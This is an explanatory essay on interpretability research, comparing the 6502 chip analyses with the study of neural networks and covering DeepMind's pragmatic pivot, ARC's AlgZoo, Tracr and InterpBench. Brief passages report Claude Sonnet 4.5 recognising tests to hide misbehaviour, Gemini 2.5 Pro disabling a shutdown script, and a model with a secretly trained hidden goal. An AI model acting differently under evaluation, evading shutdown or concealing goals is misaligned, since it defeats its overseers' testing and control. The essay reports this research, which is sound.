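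In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to reverse-engineer video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check their work against the original game, so an agent can make thousands of wrong guesses without anyone having to look at them.

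404 Media also reported that AI had written mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. A clone that does the same jobs as the original may use completely different code, so it meets a much weaker standard than a game whose bytes all match the original's.

Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the game. The compiled program contains no variable names, so the comparison can't show whether a variable called "lives" counts the player's lives. Someone has to check that by reading the code, or by changing the variable's value and continuing to play. Interpretability researchers don't have even the automatic comparison, because no compiler can turn a proposed algorithm into the exact weights of a trained network. They have to test the algorithm by comparing its outputs and intermediate steps with the network's.

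## The view that training or overall behaviour is the better thing to study

Hobbyists who rebuild old games know that somebody wrote the source code, but nobody wrote the algorithm inside a trained network. People wrote only the short program that trained it, which they understand. Some researchers conclude that this program, or the network's large-scale behaviour, is better to study than the weights. Two years after the microprocessor study, Kording was arguing for studying the training program.

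### A short program and millions of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. Students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course and can adapt it to new problems. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of them, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

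Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the weights may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. Nobody has found such rules for Go. If a game has 800 moves and 100 reasonable choices for each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and ruling out half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. They call the rules of good Go play heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small set of them would still improve a lot by learning the rest.

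They expect the same of any network that can handle the everyday world. Adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from a few principles. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and they seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Engineers couldn't readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand even the shrunken networks.

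Lillicrap and Kording explain a network in terms of principles and data. The principles, which include the network's architecture, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting weights, fit into a few equations. Most of the information in the weights comes from the data, which a researcher can describe only by saying where they came from. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists also concentrate on how brains develop and learn.

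### What the training program leaves out

A training program helps to explain why a network plays Go well and what might happen if someone changed the measure of error, but not why the network played one move rather than another. It may not even determine what kind of mechanism the network ends up with. The 50 models of fly vision described earlier had the same wiring and learned the same task, but different groups of them worked in different ways. Anyone who wants to know why one of them gave a particular response has to examine that model. Lillicrap and Kording don't claim otherwise. They say that the training program is the best understanding available "for the moment", and that someone may yet find a compact description of trained networks.

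The modular-addition network shows that learned weights sometimes have a short description that isn't in the training program, since nobody told the network to use circles. But modular addition can be defined in one line, so it is more like tic-tac-toe than Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models of simple domains, and give the example of the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. The result counts against the idea that training always produces something indescribable, but Lillicrap and Kording don't hold that idea.

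Go is a more awkward example for them than it looks. They explain incompressible weights by the complexity of the world, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at board games, learned without any human data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that its weights came from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. The usual mathematical measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity:

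K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts

AlphaZero's weights have a short description, because a program containing only the training code, the rules of the game and the random seed can reproduce them. But running this program means repeating the training, and it produces the same unexplained weights. The equivalent program for an image classifier would be much longer, because it would have to include all the training photographs.

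Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on how much computing the observer can do. They discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything from the rules. A more limited observer would do better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders, which move across the grid in a regular way. A description of these shapes is longer than the rules but far more useful to that observer. The shortest description of a system may therefore not be the one that helps people understand it, and looking for a middle level of description makes sense even when the underlying rules are simple.

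### Facts and the procedures that use them

The balloon example shows that a network's knowledge takes up space, but the procedures that use this knowledge might still be compact. Similarly, the manual for the 6502 chip lists 56 instructions, no matter how many games people write for it.

Language models may have a similar division. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and went on to run Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that a model's early layers work roughly like a database. The words "Eiffel Tower" bring up a record that includes Paris, and the rest of the model uses that record to answer a question, such as what language is spoken there. A researcher could describe how the lookup works without listing every record.

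The division isn't exact. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But it also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda attributes this to the edit drowning out the old record instead of replacing it. To predict that mistake, a researcher would need to know both what the records contain and how strongly they affect later steps.

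Go is harder to divide in this way because the long tail of rules consists of ways to judge a position, and judging positions is the procedure a researcher would want to explain. Partial descriptions can still be useful. Nanda mentions that Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted new strategic concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to chess grandmasters, including former world champions. The grandmasters learned from the network even though no one had a full account of how it plays.

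### A theory like that of gases

Physicists can't track every atom in a gas, but they can predict a lot from its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording say that many neuroscientists hope for a similar theory of the brain, with few enough variables that one person could explain it to another. They doubt that such a theory exists for complex tasks. Atoms in a gas are all alike and soon lose the effects of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They add that a compact theory couldn't perform the brain's tasks if those tasks depend on a world that can't be described compactly.

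The point about unique neurons is weaker for artificial networks. Before training, the units in a layer are interchangeable, because their weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. Theorists can study a very wide layer by following the distribution of activity across its units, much as physicists do with gases. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews many theories of this kind. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that these theories are growing into a "learning mechanics".

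This research has found that a network's error falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the amount of computing, although nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from first principles. Theorists have also worked out how to scale the learning rate as a network gets wider. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and engineers can now find a good learning rate on a small model and use nearly the same one on a large model.

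These laws predict how well a network will perform but don't identify the steps it takes. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They think researchers will probably need all three. They hope that a theory of training will explain when interpretability's assumptions hold, including the assumption that features are directions. Their position is more modest than Lillicrap and Kording's because they treat research on training as support for research on mechanisms.

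### Studying models from the top down

Others would rather start with a system's overall behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that a few parts wouldn't. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise look for large-scale regularities.

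Part of their case is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. They doubt that anyone could compress a model that far, and say that if someone could, the model might have been unnecessarily large.

But some trained networks are larger than they need to be. For example, a few lines of trigonometry can replace most of the modular-addition network. The comparison also assumes that one person must hold an explanation of the whole model in mind at once, whereas engineers look up the parts of a chip's documentation they need.

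Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good objection to relying on any summary of a model, but it also applies to their own proposal, because large-scale regularities leave out rare cases too.

Supporters of this view cite disappointing results from attempts to interpret networks. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

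Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent". Their examples show that a convincing first result needs further tests. But saliency maps were never meant to recover a network's steps, and the list leaves out successes such as Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California features.

In representation engineering, their preferred alternative, researchers look for patterns of activity across many units that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This differs less from interpretability than they suggest in their essay, because a sparse autoencoder's features are also patterns across many units. The main difference is that representation engineers choose a trait first and try to control it, without working out the steps that produce it.

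### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda's team moved towards this approach in 2025. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability had once seemed to have a low chance of being an enormously big deal, and now had a high chance of being a medium one. In December, the team explained its reasons in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering and would judge its methods by whether they helped with practical safety problems. The team answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether this meant giving up, and conceded that in a strictly technical sense it did.

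The team had spent years looking for short descriptions of networks and found progress disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors, and larger ones kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which hid what the first part had been doing. Newer models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, so there is much more to reverse-engineer. The team's overall impression was that networks have some readable structure and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". Lillicrap and Kording said something very similar about Go.

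Their main example of a better approach was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the activations produced by two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that the years of work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

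The example shows that a crude change to a model's activations can produce useful results, but interpreting them can require more understanding. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that the subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't believe this happened, but the 8% figure doesn't rule it out.

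In another case, the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Google DeepMind's team still uses sparse autoencoders for some purposes. After working on them for much of 2024, it concluded that they are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, but that simpler methods are better at detecting a concept the researcher already has in mind. In a competition at Anthropic to discover a goal that researchers had secretly trained into a model, the teams with sparse autoencoders won. The DeepMind team cautions that the competitors also had the training data, so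 some could find the goal largely by searching for suspicious documents.

### The case for continuing

Four days after the team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original aim in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025). Gao compares practical fixes to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often finds several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones.

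As evidence of progress, Gao compares a 2022 circuit with OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The circuit used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and units. Gao admits the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding might not be possible.

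One commenter on Gao's essay thought its goal was probably impossible, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can keep it all in mind. A person could look up only the details relevant to one question, but to be sure of the answer they would have to show that nothing else in the model interferes. This objection is strong against anyone who wants guarantees but weaker against someone who wants explanations that are usually right. The commenter wondered why someone who wants only that would call the goal ambitious.

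The practical approach also has critics. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thought that too many already did. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that methods that look inside a model have to beat methods that don't on the same tasks, even though they require more resources. The research that survives is then whatever scored well, even if it explained little. Sparse autoencoders illustrate the risk, since they are most useful for unexpected discoveries, which are hard to score.

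The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches AI safety theory, responded to the debate in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks. Several of them read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second largest. ARC thinks it more or less understands one with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers, but it doesn't yet understand one with 432 parameters, which reads ten and is right 95.3% of the time.

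ARC's researchers did find some structure in the larger network. One of its 16 units approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest exceeds it. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, which improves on the trained network. But the hand-built network has 22 units, and they haven't matched most of the trained network's units to units in it, so they have reconstructed the behaviour without finding out how the trained network works.

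This makes Lillicrap and Kording's explanation look incomplete. Finding the second-largest number is a simple task that requires no knowledge of the world, so complex data can't explain why the network is hard to describe. Some of the difficulty must come from the solution that training happened to find. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

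Even so, ARC became more ambitious in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's new executive director, described two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume. He considers this very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network, so a computer could search for the network and its explanation in similar ways. He gives this less than an even chance, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Those goals include separating what a network has learned about the world from the machinery that uses it.

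ARC wants explanations that predict how a model will behave in new situations, but it doesn't require that people can read them. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability. Lillicrap and Kording had suggested something similar, that a future AI might understand networks that humans never could. Such an explanation could be as long as the network's behaviour required, and people could use it to predict that a model was about to fail without understanding how the model works.

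## Whether a designed chip is a fair test for a learned network

ARC's researchers cannot yet explain a network with 432 parameters, and Jonas and Kording's analyses did not explain a chip with 3,510 transistors. It is tempting to see one failure as a preview of the other. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) comes close to doing so. It argues that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that AI interpretability "repeats the same move" on neural networks. Set out in full, the inference goes like this:

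- Neuroscientists' standard tools did not reveal how the 6502 computes, although it is fairly simple and the researchers could observe all of it.
- Interpretability researchers use the same kinds of tool.
- A trained network is no easier for such tools than the chip.
- Nobody should therefore trust these tools to explain a network.

A tool that failed on the chip could still give a correct answer about a learned network, but nobody would have good reason to believe it.

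Jonas and Kording did not make this argument, and they told readers to be sceptical about generalising from processors even to brains. They mentioned artificial networks to make a point about the brain, which may be hard to understand if it uses anything like gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, because researchers were already struggling to understand networks trained that way.

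### Old tools and new ones

Most of the tools that Jonas and Kording tried closely resemble methods used in interpretability. Some of these methods involve changing the system, while others involve only observing it.

| Tool used on the chip | Closest network tool | Does the researcher change the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Ablation | Yes, with both |
| Tuning curve | Labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it | No, with either |
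| Matrix factorisation | Sparse autoencoder | No, but researchers can go on to change a feature and watch the output |
| Granger causality | Attribution graph | No with Granger causality; researchers calculate a graph from weights and then test it by changing features |
| None | Activation patching | Yes |

*The Giant Hippocampus* describes three methods as correlation maps: mapping a model's attention patterns, training probing classifiers (small models that predict some property from a network's activations), and activation patching. That description is fair for attention maps and probes but wrong for patching, which changes the network's calculation.

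Lesions and ablations are the most alike, but they can differ in how much the researcher measures. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game drew its first frame. Someone who ablates part of a network can measure how far its error rises. Lesions in animals also have graded effects. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. But after losing an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

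An ablation is also more informative if it tests a prediction. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives an example about units that respond to curves. If single units matter, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the unit is. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many units, deleting such a pattern should reduce accuracy more than deleting any one unit. Jonas and Kording had no comparable predictions about their transistors.

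Feature labels share the main weakness of tuning curves, because both depend on correlation. A label based only on the strongest responses can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example of a unit that responds most to images of random noise. A program that searches for the unit's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like those images.

Factorisation and sparse autoencoders have almost the same mathematical form. If x is the activity at one moment, the two methods approximate it as:

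- Factorisation: x ≈ Wh, where h contains six numbers
- Sparse autoencoder: x ≈ W₂a, where a contains thousands or millions of numbers, nearly all of them zero

Jonas and Kording used only six patterns for the whole chip, so they were likely to find signals that affect many transistors much of the time, such as the clock. A sparse autoencoder could in principle have a separate feature for something rare, such as a particular instruction. But neither method shows how one step of a computation leads to the next, so Lindsey and colleagues also try to describe the computations built on the features.

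The claim that the tools are of the same kind is therefore only partly true. Interpretability researchers also know every weight in the network, an advantage no tool gives a neuroscientist. They can use the weights to calculate an influence that a neuroscientist using Granger causality has to estimate from timing.

### Newer methods on the 6502

The obvious way to settle this would be to try the newer tools on the 6502. No published study seems to have used sparse autoencoders, transcoders or attribution graphs to work out how the chip computes, though two studies come fairly close.

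Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, tried to improve on methods such as Granger causality. They disturbed the simulated chip's transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were cause and effect. They then trained a transformer on half of the transistors to recognise such pairs from recordings of the undisturbed chip, and tested it on the other half.

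Each method's score is its average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every causal pair above every non-causal pair. On Donkey Kong, the transformer scored 0.48, while correlation and Granger causality each scored 0.13. The transformer did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, although it had trained only on Donkey Kong.

Some of the original failure was therefore due to the tools, not the chip. However, the transformer needed many examples with known answers from the same chip, and getting the equivalent for a brain would require disturbing a great many neurons individually. A list of causes and effects also isn't an algorithm, and on the chip that list changes from moment to moment. Disturbing transistor 452 affected many other transistors at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier moments.

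Benster suggests a way to get from causes to functions. A researcher would control the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then on a handful to identify logic gates, and then on larger circuits such as adders. With the wiring diagram, the researcher could combine the results into the kind of hierarchy that engineers use. A one-bit adder has only eight input combinations, and an adder for two bytes and a carry has 17 input bits and 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, which is still manageable to test. It is harder to decide which transistors form a circuit before testing it. Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy, and the same doubt applies to neural networks.

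In the other study, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which tests can distinguish a correct explanation from a broken one. They used ten systems that already had accepted explanations, ranging from a gas to a small transformer. For the 6502, they paired the transistor-level simulation with each of two models, one made of logic gates and the other of instructions, and worked out by hand which transistors corresponded to which parts of each model.

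The most successful tests used causal abstraction, the idea that an explanation and a system should respond alike to matching changes. For example, a researcher could change the accumulator in both the instruction-level model and the simulation, let both run, then translate the transistors' states back into register values and compare them with the model's. Méloux and colleagues average the disagreement over many such changes:

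error = average of D(E after change ν, τ(M after change μ))

Here E is the explanation, M is the system, and τ translates the system's states into the explanation's terms. The change μ to the system corresponds to ν, and D measures how much the two results differ.

They also scramble the parts of the system that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. Suppose the adder's sum digit passed through an XOR gate whose other input was an extra wire that is normally 0. Changing the wire would flip the sum digit, but a test that changed only A, B and the carry would never reveal this.

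Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty tests, including tests of whether outputs matched and whether a variable could be decoded from the system's activity. Only their own measure detected the fault in all six deliberately difficult cases. Interchange-intervention accuracy, which copies internal states from one run into another but compares only the final outputs, detected it in two. For most systems, their measure could detect a bad explanation with about 30 changes. Rare errors take more changes to find, on the order of a thousand if the explanation fails on one input in a thousand.

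Jonas and Kording wrote that it would be reasonably easy to test the right structure if they had a way of hypothesising it. Méloux and colleagues support this for the 6502, but their method doesn't produce the hypothesis. They also warn that a bad explanation could pass if someone invented a complicated enough translation.

### Layers designed to hide one another

The strongest objection to using a chip as the test is that engineered systems are very different from learned ones. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, makes this case and calls the difference "abstraction segregation". Engineers build computers in layers, each with a fixed interface that hides its workings from the layers above and below, so people who design transistors and people who write video games hardly have to think about each other's work. The 6502 dates from 1975 and Donkey Kong from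 1981, so the chip's designers could not have had the game in mind.

Learning doesn't separate the layers in this way. In the simplest form of gradient descent, each training step changes a weight w by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w,

where L is the network's error and η is the learning rate. The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how much the error would change if w changed slightly. Every weight therefore moves according to its effect on what the whole network does. The essay argues that brains also have to change gradually and can't redesign one part from scratch behind a fixed interface.

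If this is right, activity inside a brain or a network should be more closely related to the outside world than activity inside a chip. The essay cites neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and experiments in which researchers erased specific memories in animals. Researchers have also found millions of interpretable features in language models and used some to steer the models' output, but nobody found anything like these results in the 6502.

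The author presents the explanation as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. The author also writes that researchers can find internal variables that track the world, and can sometimes control behaviour by changing them, but can't explain a brain or a language model as precisely as people can explain how turning a key starts an engine. So the objection is a good reason to expect these tools to reveal more about a network than about a chip, but not to expect them to recover a complete algorithm.

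It also shows that "no easier" is ambiguous. According to the essay, people understand microprocessors much better than language models because they can consult the design. The chip is harder only for someone who has to work everything out by watching it run.

### The program and the processor

The lesion experiment has a further problem that the other analyses mostly avoid. Jonas and Kording broke the processor and recorded what happened to the games, which are separate programs that the 6502 reads from memory. This can show which transistors Donkey Kong needs, but it doesn't explain how the processor or the game works.

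In Olah's comparison between networks and software, a network's architecture corresponds to the processor and its weights correspond to the program. On that view, ablating a unit is more like deleting a few lines of Donkey Kong than like breaking a transistor, and someone who deleted the lines that move the barrels might well learn something about the game. This considerably weakens the inference from the chip to networks, because the lesions were made to the processor, and interpretability researchers already understand its counterpart, the architecture.

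Ablation can still mislead in a learned network, though. A large language model uses the same weights to translate a sentence, add two numbers and write code, much as the 6502 uses the same adder for every game. If removing a unit stops the model from adding but not from translating, the unit might do arithmetic, or something more general that the translation didn't require. Concluding from this result alone that the unit does arithmetic would repeat the mistake behind the "Donkey Kong transistor", which can occur in any system whose parts have many uses.

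### Meaningful units that hardly matter

To the objection that brains differ from chips, Jonas and Kording replied that a brain also contains many modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, that its rhythms may act as clock signals, and that a few of its connections may matter more than most of its activity. Even the primary visual cortex contains very varied cells side by side, although neuroscientists often assume that each brain area has one function. Jonas and Kording saw "little reason" to think their methods would be more meaningful on brains.

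Some of these reasons for comparing a chip with a brain apply less well to artificial networks. Many networks have no rhythms, for example. The reply also doesn't address how learning shapes a system. Jonas and Kording mention that evolution is dramatically different from a small team designing a chip over a few years, but they don't consider whether this difference might make the parts of a brain easier to interpret.

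Evidence from trained networks is a better reply. Leavitt and Morcos review research on selective units, which respond much more to some kinds of input than to others. One well-known example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text-predicting network whose activation tracked whether the text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. This is the reverse of the Donkey Kong result, where the transistors were necessary for a game but had nothing to do with it in particular.

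In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that networks with more selective units didn't perform better on new data, and sometimes performed worse. Another group got similar results when it removed one unit at a time, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when it removed many together. A third group found that in language networks, removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

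Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because training has already adjusted the rest of the network to them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty during training that discouraged units from responding differently to different classes of input. The networks largely didn't need this selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. In a follow-up study, reducing selectivity also made networks better at handling corrupted inputs.

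This experiment counts against the simplest version of the essay's argument. Training adjusts every weight towards the desired behaviour, but it doesn't have to give any single unit a recognisable meaning. The meaning may still be in directions across many units, which is where interpretability researchers now usually look. Leavitt and Morcos themselves recommend studying such distributed patterns. They also praise an experiment on image-generating networks in which changing certain sets of units controlled whether windows or people appeared.

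Gao and colleagues' sparse models show that learned systems also differ a good deal in how easy they are to interpret.

### Testing the tools on networks

If a chip is a doubtful stand-in for a learned system, researchers could test the tools on systems that learn. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes this for neuroscience. An artificial network is as easy to observe and alter as a simulated chip, but its units combine many weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do. Networks trained to recognise objects can also predict activity in primate visual cortex. Lindsay requires only that a network satisfy the assumptions built into the tool, not that it work like a brain.

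Jonas and Kording wanted a system with a known answer. Lindsay thinks that not knowing the answer is an advantage, because researchers who know what they are looking for may steer the analysis towards it. A tool that reveals an unexpected mechanism has also passed a harder test. She would judge each tool by the experiments it leads to, using four grades:

1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
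2. They provide some intuition but are too vague to act on.
3. They suggest a specific new experiment.
4. Researchers do the experiment, and it confirms the insight.

Her worked example is a network that identifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of noise. Demixed principal component analysis looks for patterns of activity that each vary with only one thing, such as the digit or the type of noise. The tool has failed if the patterns remain mixed, but if they separate, the researcher can remove the noise patterns and check whether the network recognises digits more accurately, as it should. On this scale, the factorisation that found the 6502's clock would not get the top grade, because Jonas and Kording didn't follow it with an experiment.

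Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every result, because otherwise failures tend to go unreported. Her paper proposes this programme but doesn't carry it out. As early evidence, she cites the research on selective units, which suggests that neuroscientists have put too much weight on the tuning of single cells. She also cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. The study tested a popular method that compares neural systems by looking at which inputs each one represents as similar. The results partly reflected features of the networks that had nothing to do with their function. Analysing how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent insights.

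Most artificial networks have no random noise or rhythms, so Lindsay thinks it would be difficult to use them to check methods that analyse either. The 6502 chip remains useful for checking methods that analyse rhythms, because it produced brain-like rhythms whose origin Jonas and Kording knew. Lindsay has since argued that the study of brains and AI systems could merge into one field. The Transmitter reports that she called this field "neural systems understanding" and expected neuroscience to benefit most.

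Lindsay's standard of success is demanding, but a tool could meet it and still suggest the wrong mechanism. If removing the noise patterns makes the digit network more accurate, this confirms that those patterns were interfering. It doesn't show how the network separates digits from noise, and several algorithms could do this and pass the same test. Lindsay accepts that the procedure is imperfect and requires subjective judgements. To know whether a tool has found the right algorithm, and not just a useful one, a researcher still needs a network whose algorithm is already known.

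## Whether the tools find an algorithm that is already known

Researchers can get a transformer with a known algorithm by writing a short program and translating it into weights, or by training a network while forcing it to follow an algorithm they have chosen. They can then run an interpretability tool on the network and compare the results with the real mechanism, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip.

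### Turning a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) took the first route with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes the value at each token position separately, as an MLP layer does. The other kind moves information between positions, as an attention layer does. For each position, it selects a set of positions and averages some value over them.

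One of their examples calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three lines:

- is_x = 1 if the token is "x", and 0 otherwise
- prevs = for each position, select that position and all earlier ones
- frac_prevs = the average of is_x over the selected positions

For the input "x a c x", the program gives these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
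| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each node could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited.
3. It translates each node into a small MLP or attention block, using a library of blocks that people designed by hand.
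4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each one runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and joins the blocks together.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

The compiled network for this program keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP layer writes is_x, and the second attention layer writes frac_prevs. The first attention layer and the second MLP layer do nothing and are there only because a transformer has to alternate attention and MLP layers. Since every number has a label, a researcher can tell at once whether a tool has described the network correctly.

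### Making the networks more realistic

A compiled network is much easier to read than a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, so it has no superposition. RASP also can't express a calculation that makes one word slightly more likely than another, which is much of what circuits in language models do. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard passing a test on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. A tool might pass only because these networks are so simple, or fail only because it relies on some feature of trained networks that they lack.

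They tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the compression and freezing all the other weights. The network that counts x's worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14, and at eight it had dropped the inputs for letters other than x. But a network that sorts numbers changed its method slightly, even though training penalised every difference from the original's layers. The original marks each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth.

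Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, took the second route and trained new networks to follow known circuits. They first decide which attention heads and MLP layers of the new network should carry out which steps of a compiled one. The remaining parts have no assigned step. Training then reduces three kinds of error:

- Behaviour: the network should give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
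- Interchange: if someone copies the value of one step from another input, and does the same to the matching part of the new network, both should give the same answer.
- Strictness: if someone copies activations from another input into a part with no assigned step, the answer shouldn't change.

The behaviour and interchange errors come from an earlier training method, and Gupta and colleagues added strictness. Without it, unassigned parts can contribute to the computation even when every assigned part responds correctly to interchanges. This happened in the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained with the earlier method.

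The resulting networks look much more like ordinarily trained ones. For the task of counting x's, Gupta and colleagues compared weight distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled version and 0.16 for the new one.

However, the ground truth is less certain than in a compiled network. All 16 of the main networks passed every interchange and strictness test on held-out inputs. But when Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero, which they hadn't done in training, some outputs changed. In the worst of the 16, zeroing a typical unassigned part changed three-quarters of the answers. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true". They also point out that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable, because it can put a network into a state it would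 never reach by itself.

### Which methods found the planted circuits

InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues used the main 16 to compare five methods for finding circuits:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, tests one connection at a time, and deletes it if the output barely changes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses derivatives to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once.
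- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages derivatives taken at several points, which makes the estimates more accurate.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without spoiling the output.
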